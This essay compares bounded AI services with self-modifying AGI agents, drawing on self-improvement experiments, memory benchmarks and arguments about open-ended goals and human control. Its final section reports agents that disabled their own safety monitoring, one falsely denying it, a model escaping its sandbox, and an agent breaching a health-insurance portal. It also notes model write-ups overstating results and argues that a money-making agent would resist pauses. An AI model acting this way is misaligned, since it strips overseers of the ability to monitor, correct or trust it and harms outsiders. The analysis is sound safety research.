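A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it could still gain. The results below include 95 percent margins of error.

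| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses a long history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Stores memories and retrieves the relevant ones (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
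| Keeps the whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Maintains a playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Memory clearly helped, but the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the playbook and the notes, but Mem0 and plain history produced equal gains when used with the same model. Sonnet's results fit Patel's complaint about summaries, since the model learned less from its own notes than from the full record.

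The average hides large differences between jobs. The top system learned quickly in sales forecasting, where its scores had risen by the third problem, but it gained almost nothing in poker, disease studies or work on an unfamiliar codebase. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite being told that the answers were wrong. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and each sequence had only tens of problems, so the results can't show what a newer model would learn in a year at one company.

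Longer records can make an agent perform worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared memory that a model writes once, from all its past attempts, with memory that it revises batch by batch, as an agent at work would have to. The revised memory scored 17 to 38 points lower. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), describes a similar finding in which a model's repeatedly rewritten notes helped at first but eventually made it perform worse than it did with no memory. The damage came from the amount of rewriting, not from any single bad entry. A service that keeps no memory between jobs is therefore a serious competitor, even though it never improves.

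Memory seems to work better when it is managed the way developers release software. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds containing several families of task. They accepted a new skill only after running code to test it, and used it only on the family it came from, which improved their results. When the researchers let the agents use the same skills on every family, a skill that helped with one kind of repair could lower overall performance. The same danger exists for a firm's habits, which is a reason to keep separate memories for separate clients even when one model serves them all.

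Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights as it works, so their benchmark leaves out the form of learning that most clearly separates an AGI agent from a service. Continual weight updates might capture skills that notes can't, such as playing the saxophone. Greenblatt thought AI systems learned less from each example than people do and were worse at judging whether they had done something well, but expected both to improve. Until then, a system that trains on its own judgments of its work risks learning its mistakes.

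A system that learns on the job would also be harder to trust. In Lijo's example, an employer had to check 352 drafts without finding a mistake before it was safe to stop checking. With a fixed version, all 352 drafts are evidence about the system that will write the next one. An outside upgrade weakens that evidence on a known date, and the employer can go back to the old version if the new one does worse. If the weights change after every draft, the employer has checked one draft each from 352 slightly different systems, none of which will write the next draft.

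## Self-improvement with and without a self-modifying agent

An AI editor that learns a client's habits gets better at editing. I. J. Good imagined a machine that gets better at designing machines, including its own successors. Drexler thought that kind of improvement didn't require a system to rewrite itself. If it does, an AGI agent offers something that services can't match.

### Tools that build better tools

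In Drexler's description of AI development, the technology as a whole improves itself without any single system doing so, much as engineers use machine tools to make more accurate machine tools. Developers combine existing components and training methods into a new system, train it, and revise it when they see the results. Some of the new systems then help with research. When Drexler was writing, programs already searched for better network designs and training settings. Developers use the better components that such programs produce to build better programs.

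Drexler expected AI progress per unit of human effort to rise without obvious limit. If people do a share *h* of the research work, each hour they put in supports 1/*h* hours of research. Automating half the work doubles the research done per human hour, and automating 99 percent raises it a hundredfold. This calculation ignores the cost of computing, which can slow research even when human labor is no longer the bottleneck.

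Drexler argues that any technology able to produce a self-improving agent could speed up open development first, but this is only about which comes first. A company with an excellent open research process might still find that a self-modifying agent improved faster, though the agent would need some advantage that the process lacks. Gwern and Richard Ngo each suggested one.

### Choosing what to learn

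Gwern's economic argument was that people slow machines down. The rest of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agency also makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses how to learn will learn better than one that learns from whatever it is given. Such a system can choose which part of a question to focus on and how long to compute. During training, it can choose which examples to study and how much to change after each mistake. It can also request new data or search for a better design for its own network.

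Suppose a laboratory wants to find the melting point of a new material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Each test shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. A learner that receives results for random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests, while one that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten. On simple problems like this, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

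Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except to answer. It therefore performs at least as well as the tool, and better wherever other actions help.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it will operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern acknowledged that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train. The proof therefore applies to what an agent could eventually achieve, and a buyer with a fixed budget might still do better with a tool.

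An agent that can rewrite itself can always decide not to, so the proof could extend to self-modification if the agent decides well. If it decides badly, rewriting can leave it worse off than before, as the experiments on memory showed.

Many of Gwern's examples also involve one system making choices for another. For example, a program that searches for network designs is designing something other than itself. Gwern also imagined a cloud service to which customers would upload their data and objectives. A large network would design a network for each customer, using what it had learned from thousands of earlier orders. This is very close to Drexler's service for developing new services.

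Rohin Shah replied similarly to a reader who raised Gwern's argument. He said that separate services can work on improving cognition, so a system of services gets the benefit without becoming an AGI agent. He still expected agents to outperform services, because removing the boundaries between services would often improve performance. This argument for integration would hold even if the integrated system never changed itself.

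### The intelligence forklift

In 2023 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questioned whether agency was the main source of intelligence. Barak agreed that agents were useful and didn't insist on keeping a person involved in every decision. But he thought it was hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model to make predictions from a fixed dataset. He called the result an "intelligence forklift". In a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, he said, 99.9 percent of the computation went into building the forklift, and a light adapter made it useful. He thought developers could add agency to an already intelligent model in the same way.

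Reasoning models have since made this picture less accurate. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with more reinforcement learning than o1, was much better at competitive programming. This supports Gwern's argument. Gwern's own example was DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

Barak was still right that intelligence and agency can come from separate stages of development. Reasoning models start as text predictors and become more intelligent by acting during training, while a separate process changes their weights. Good evidence now supports Gwern's argument, but that evidence concerns a kind of agency that services can also have.

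### Optimising harder

Ngo accepted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that services might come first, but expected unified agents to overtake them eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would be "optimising harder for self-improvement". Only the second reason is distinct from the earlier argument about integration.

Suppose a system of services is ten times as capable as an agent and improves by 20 percent a year. If the agent puts more effort into improving itself and gains 50 percent a year, it catches up in a little over ten years. The size of the head start matters less than whether the difference in growth rates lasts.

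It isn't obvious why a self-modifying agent's advantage would last. A company can devote 90 percent of its computing to developing better services if it expects the investment to pay off. An agent with an open-ended goal might invest more than any company would, but its advantage would then come from the amount invested, which a company could match without a system that rewrites itself. An agent that devoted nearly all its resources to improving itself would also do very little for its owner in the meantime.

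### An agent that rewrites its code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system works as follows:

1. Start with a simple coding agent, made of a language model, a command line and a tool for editing files.
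2. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with high scores and few working descendants are more likely to be chosen.
3. Have the parent read the records of its own test results, propose a new feature, and add it to a copy of its code.
4. Test the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Put it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, then return to step 2.

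The system did this 80 times without changing the language model's weights. A human engineer might have chosen many of the features it added. For example, it learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

The researchers also ran ablations, which are versions with one part removed or changed. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages.

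| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the full system gained 30 points, and it still gained 19 when the starting agent wrote every change. The other 11 depended on letting improved agents make the changes. The archive mattered more, since scores barely rose without it. On Polyglot, letting improved agents make the changes added 10 points, but that is only five tasks out of 50 and could be chance.

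Improved agents seem to have been better at rewriting. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent wrote every change.

But the ablation compares an improving rewriter with one that nobody ever upgrades. In Drexler's model, developers would upgrade the rewriter. They could have one service edit another, test the result, and use the better version for the next round of editing.

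That is nearly what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A parent doesn't change while it is working. It writes a new version, a fixed program tests that version, and the archive keeps the old one. This makes the system more like an automated software company than an agent that modifies itself while in use. Someone could describe the same run as a series of services developing their replacements without changing any of the scores. The 11 points are evidence for improving the system that makes the improvements, but not for doing so inside a single agent.

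Developers can also use the improvements with a different model from the one that found them. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 percent with the best SWE-bench agent's code, compared with 19.0 percent with the starting code. The best Polyglot agent's code transferred less well, gaining only about one point with either of two other models.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial agents. The minimal *mini-swe-agent* later scored much higher with a newer model. Waiting for a better model would therefore have achieved more than rewriting the code around the old one, although a company can do both.

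### A fixed search with an outside judge

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs without rewriting itself. A person gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator program that scores solutions. Language models alter some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new ones, and the best join the pool of programs available for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the search also keeps the programs varied, for instance in length and complexity, so that it doesn't settle on one approach too early.

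| Part of the process | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | A program for the user's problem | The agent's own tools and workflow |
| What writes the changes | The same language models throughout | A version of the agent from the archive |
| What judges the changes | The user's evaluator | A fixed set of programming tasks |
| Do the model's weights change? | No | No |

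One of AlphaEvolve's results illustrates Drexler's loop. According to Google Cloud, the system made an important routine in Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its changes, so it helped speed up the training of its own future components without modifying itself.

The loop is still weak. The routine must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, since speeding it up by 23 percent saved just 1 percent overall. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent, and the easiest ones probably come first.

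Fixed search also needs a lot of human preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical work in which experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A self-modifying agent has the same problem, because it also needs a way to tell whether a change has helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relied on benchmarks that people had already built.

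The two teams tested their systems on different problems, so the scores don't show which design is better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares fixed searches with one another, and its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting itself. That makes sense for programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own code. The system also has a fixed, human-designed step that guides what the agent looks for when it plans a change.

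A later team with the same lead author removed both limits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined two parts in one editable program. A task agent does the job, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. They tried the design on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are median test scores from five runs, where 1 is a perfect score for the paper predictions:

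| Version | Paper predictions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent stays fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, with instructions that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Meta agent can rewrite itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The system did much better when the meta agent could rewrite itself than when it was fixed. But the zeros for paper predictions exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent got zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The lead over the version with human-written instructions could be due to chance. The clearest benefit was that people didn't have to write new instructions for each task.

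The next experiment was the most informative for comparing agents with services. The researchers took meta agents that had improved themselves on papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best new grader typically scored 0.62, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Meta agents from the version with human instructions did no better than the original, so the self-improving ones had learned something more general. Among other things, they had added code to track which changes worked.

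A fixed meta agent that builds graders on request is a service. In another experiment, the researchers also transferred the task agents and let the meta agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. The score was 0.64, compared with 0.63 after 50 rounds with fixed meta agents, so further self-modification made almost no difference.

However, those fixed meta agents came from self-modification. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a separate development service could have produced equally good ones with the same budget, the comparison needed to evaluate Drexler's claim. They also acknowledged that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and tests stayed fixed, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments.

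Other successors change different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do, because the agent with the highest score isn't always the one with the most potential for further improvement (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Live-SWE-Agent comes closer to modifying itself while in use, since it changes its own tools as it works on a software problem (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). But the problem is still a bounded job, so a task-focused service can do this too.

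### AI systems as AI researchers

All of these systems search for changes that improve a score. Much of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Model efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of sixteenfold per year.

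This is strong evidence that AI can do part of the research in Drexler's loop, and the arrangement resembles the one he describes. One system chose the experiments and another carried them out. Neither had to rewrite itself, and each new model came from its developer.

Results are worse when models have to judge written proposals. Anthropic's TASTE, a separate test from TasteVal, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* (August 2026) that the best model agreed 60 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results don't conflict with those from TasteVal, because TASTE measures agreement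 with human opinion and TasteVal measures how much a model gets out of its experiments.

Inventing something new is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

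Drexler's loop therefore still depends on people for some of its most important steps. A self-modifying agent would need the same research skills to improve itself, so this dependence doesn't favour such an agent. None of these tests compared a system that changes itself with one that doesn't, so they can't show a gain from self-modification.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. In an open process, someone else can run the new method and find that it achieves 2 percent of the expected gain. An agent that relied on its own write-ups could adopt the method and then use the altered version of itself to judge the next change.

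## Open-ended goals: private gain and public risk

The self-improving systems in these experiments worked toward scores that people had chosen and stopped when the run ended. The classic AGI agent, by contrast, has a goal with no end point. Anyone who pays for such an agent has to want something that a series of limited jobs can't provide, and Drexler doubted that competition would create many such customers.

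### Advice without a handover

Drexler separated tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. A slow tactical decision may be worthless, so he expected competition to push people into letting AI act directly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and vaguer criteria but are less urgent. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can choose among them and get most of the benefit without giving up control.

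The delay matters little when a plan lasts years. A company that spends a week choosing a five-year plan uses 0.4 percent of the plan's time, while an officer who takes a minute to approve a defensive missile may use all the time available. Leaders can also authorise fast responses in advance. US nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades, provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler thought few surprises would call for an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed. Even then, he wrote, a leader could scan a list of good options and quickly choose one by instinct.

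An advisory system doesn't need to know exactly what its client wants. It can limit itself to dropping options that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. Suppose one factory plan earns $5 million and cuts 50 jobs, another earns $8 million and cuts 200 jobs, and a third earns $4 million and cuts 100 jobs. The system can drop the third because the first earns more and cuts fewer jobs. A person then chooses between the first two by deciding whether an extra $3 million is worth losing another 150 jobs.

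But an adviser can also take control in practice if the leader approves whatever is most persuasive. An adviser rewarded for the company's profits has a reason to oversell the plan it expects to earn the most. Drexler's remedy was to optimise each proposal for what would happen if the client accepted it, with no reward for getting it accepted. He admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

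When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, one reader objected that speed would matter at every level of a war. If one army automates slightly more of its decisions than its enemy, it can act while the enemy is still deciding. Each side then has to match the other until both have automated everything. Another reader answered that no army would accept a weapon that modifies itself, because the version in the field might not be the version that passed the tests. The first reader replied that self-modification wasn't important, and that the advantage came from having one system see the whole situation and make the decisions. This is a good argument for autonomy and integration, but it doesn't require an open-ended goal, since a commander could order such a system to defend one stretch of coast until a set date.

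### The redundant chief executive

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo expected people to lose the job of choosing among options to AI. He imagined a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once the executive can't improve on the work of either, the company has no reason to keep the position. The separate systems then merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, and somebody may give it an unlimited goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo added that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

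A company could find out whether its chief executive still improves on the AI's decisions by recording what happens when the executive overrules it. Suppose the executive does so ten times a year, and each decision gains the company $1 million if the executive is right and loses it $1 million if not. An executive who is right six times gains the company $2 million, while one who is right three times loses it $4 million. A board that kept these records would eventually tell the second executive to stop overruling the AI.

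Drexler predicted that senior leaders would keep their authority unless someone forced them out, perhaps because they had lost the trust of more powerful people. That exception covers Ngo's case, since the board and the shareholders are more powerful than the chief executive. But replacing the executive with an AI system doesn't require giving the system an unlimited goal. Boards give human executives annual targets and budgets, and they could give the system a year, $50 million and a list of forbidden methods. A yearly review would cost a large company very little.

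Owners may still choose not to supervise AI systems closely. An investor who wrote about Drexler's model thought the effort of supervision would tempt people to give AI systems broader goals, and used an imaginary pizza company as an example. With a few hundred employees, the founder can control every policy, but this takes most of the founder's attention. With thousands, the founder has to share a general vision and let other people work out the details. If the founder later invests in many companies, those investments mostly reward profit, with little control over how each company earns it. Shareholders can supervise loosely partly because employees sometimes refuse to do something illegal or cruel. If AI did the work, shareholders would need some substitute for those refusals.

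### A machine for making money

Drexler gave "money-maximizers" as an example of agents with open-ended goals that people might build, and wrote that they presented "particularly difficult problems". A commenter on his 2023 review used the example to object that services can do all the productive work in an economy, but an individual may simply want more dollars in the bank. The commenter thought an AGI agent that could pursue this goal by any means, with almost no supervision, would be enormously valuable in an economy that encourages rent-seeking (getting a larger share of existing wealth without creating more).

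Services could come close to matching an agent with an open-ended goal. An owner could order a one-month job, such as earning as much as possible with $10,000 while following certain rules, and renew it every month. If each job earns $1,000 and takes the owner an hour to review, at $60 an hour, an agent that never needs a review saves the owner $60 a month, or 6 percent of the earnings. A service judged on one month's cash might also turn down an investment that pays off in the third month, but the owner can prevent most of this by counting the value of unfinished investments.

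High-frequency trading is harder, because nobody can review trades as they happen. The investor with the pizza example suggested ways to limit a trading program without slowing it down. Developers could finish training and make all the strategic choices before trading starts. They could also have the program respond only to patterns in numbers, regardless of what the numbers represent. A separate process would improve the program between sessions. The investor expected such designs to bring the same benefits in most cases.

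The agent still lets its owner avoid knowing how it makes money. If a monthly report shows that the profits came from customers who misunderstood their contracts, the owner has to approve of this or stop it. An owner who gets no report can keep the money and plead ignorance. This benefits the owner at the customers' expense. It is also risky for the owner, since the investor doubted that an AI choosing its own way to make money would avoid schemes like Bernard Madoff's, which look profitable until they collapse.

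An owner who uses services could remain just as ignorant by having a program renew the monthly job forever and never reading the reports. The arrangement as a whole would then have no limit, even though each job did. The money-maker is therefore not a strong example of value that only an AGI agent can provide. Limits protect other people only if someone uses them to check the work.

### The chance to seize power

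Wei Dai worried about people who would rush to build an agent before anyone had prepared a defence. This worry is also relevant to the agent's value. Dai argued that the chance to take over the world would by itself be a compelling motive for many people.

Rohin Shah guessed Drexler would answer that an agent would not be much more capable than a full set of services, so having one would not be enough to take over the world. People might try to take over with services, and might succeed, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only about accidents, not deliberate misuse. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Drexler's report. If agents added so little, defences against people using services would also work against agents, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss agents separately. Shah suspected Drexler did so to answer readers who, like Shah, expected agents to perform better.

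Power is relative, so it can be worth a great deal to one person while adding nothing to the world's total. Drexler made a similar point about what Nick Bostrom called cognitive superpowers, such as exceptional skill at hacking or strategic planning. By Bostrom's definition, at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, so even a small lead could be very attractive.

However, the lead doesn't have to come from an AGI agent. Another reader of Drexler's work imagined the United States dominating the world with AI services after secretly developing much better hardware for running neural networks. Rivals might steal its software but couldn't run it, so they could no longer deter an attack by threatening to respond in kind.

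An agent with its own open-ended goal would also be dangerous to anyone who used it to seize power. Suppose a plotter has a 10 percent chance of seizing power with AI services. With an agent, the attempt has a 15 percent chance of success, but the agent ends up in control in half of the successes, so the plotter's own chance falls to 7.5 percent. The agent would therefore appeal mainly to plotters who overestimate their control over it, as many people might.

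Whoever runs AI services can refuse to help someone plotting to seize power. A plotter with a private copy of the models and no safeguards wouldn't have that problem, whether the system's tasks were bounded or open-ended. Such a system would be useful for seizing power mostly because nobody else could stop it.

In 2023 Drexler wrote that he expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry people. To protect against them, he proposed giving security systems far more resources for intelligence gathering and planning than any attacker has. That could work against both agents and services, but only if the defenders start first, and Dai saw no reason to assume that they would.

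### Who pays for the damage

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. To see how it affects the choice between an agent and services, let *g* be the owner's extra gain from using the agent, and *t* the part of that gain that comes out of other people's pockets. Let *p* be the added chance of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, and *s* the share of that harm the owner would have to pay for. Then

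private value = *g* − *s* × *p* × *H*

social value = *g* − *t* − *p* × *H*

Suppose an agent would raise a company's yearly profit by $50 million, with $20 million of that taken from competitors and customers. It would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose at most the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. The agent is therefore worth $49 million a year to the company but costs society as a whole $970 million a year.

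Experience would probably never lead the company to correct this. After ten years, it would have a 99 percent chance of having seen no disaster. If 50 such companies made the same choice independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 percent each year.

This is why the amount of safety that would justify giving up AI agents depends so much on who is asked. Sytsma's calculation was made for a planner for the whole economy, who would count the full $1 billion, while an owner would count only $1 million. Compulsory insurance could close the gap, because an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $1 billion a year, and the company would then stay with services. But somebody would have to estimate a 1-in-1,000 risk for a system with no history of disasters.

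Owners of services don't pay for all the damage their services cause either. The formulas count only the agent's added risk, so they give a reason to prefer services only to the extent that services are safer. Drexler thought services were safer, mainly because developers can test and check separate parts.

### Curiosity and bragging rights

Some people may want an AGI agent for reasons unrelated to profit or power. Drexler had already named curiosity and long-standing ambition. In 2023 he added bragging rights, the inertia of ideas and institutions, and the convenience of picturing an AI system as a person. He didn't think any of these justified an increase in existential risk. Ngo expected the convenience of picturing AI as a person to bias researchers against a different approach even if it worked equally well, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals.

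Services can't satisfy someone who wants to create an artificial being, however well they translate or do accounting. The number of people who act on that desire depends on the price. Someone building an AGI agent for $10 billion probably needs a business plan, but if advanced services bring the cost down to $10,000, people can build one just out of curiosity.

### What companies say about control

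In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should give decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argued that once the evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, if AI becomes better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control.

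Mills also cited past remarks in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, objected to a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

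Amodei makes a distinction similar to Drexler's but draws the line in a different place. Designing a drug takes years and involves choices that Drexler would probably call strategic, such as which approach to fund. Drexler would have people make those choices with AI advice, whereas Amodei sees benefits in letting AI do the whole job in many cases. Both positions are compatible with services, because the job ends when the drug is ready. Mills takes a less compatible example from a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing resources never ends, so those systems would have an open-ended job with authority over everyone.

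The dispute is better evidence of how companies want to be seen than of what their customers want. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei also said that all the AI companies were building products to automate increasingly complex work, which task-focused agents can do.

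On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Fox Business, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

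Under Microsoft's draft code, if a model could finish, say, 2 percent more of its jobs by getting around a restriction, customers would have to do without that work or arrange permission for it. A system built to make money without limits would put its earnings ahead of restrictions and shutdown, because it earns nothing when switched off. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company intends but not of what buyers will accept.

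### What agent incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI has already borne some of the risks of its agents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concerns about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

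A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. The August pause, which covered some reinforcement learning, was planned to last two weeks. During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

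Some of the costs are permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass one review before employees can use it and another before its release, and each review delays the income from the model.

Outsiders were harmed too. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

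Several of the incidents happened during assigned work. The one involving Hugging Face arose from a model evaluation. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two more cases, which OpenAI described that month, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

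Limiting an agent's job therefore doesn't guarantee limits on the methods it uses. This weakens Drexler's case for the safety of services, and it means an AGI agent adds less risk than it would if bounded agents always behaved well. But assigned jobs at least gave OpenAI natural places to stop, review its safeguards and start again. If an agent were meant to make money forever, its owner would lose income every day it was paused, and the agent would have a reason to prevent a pause.
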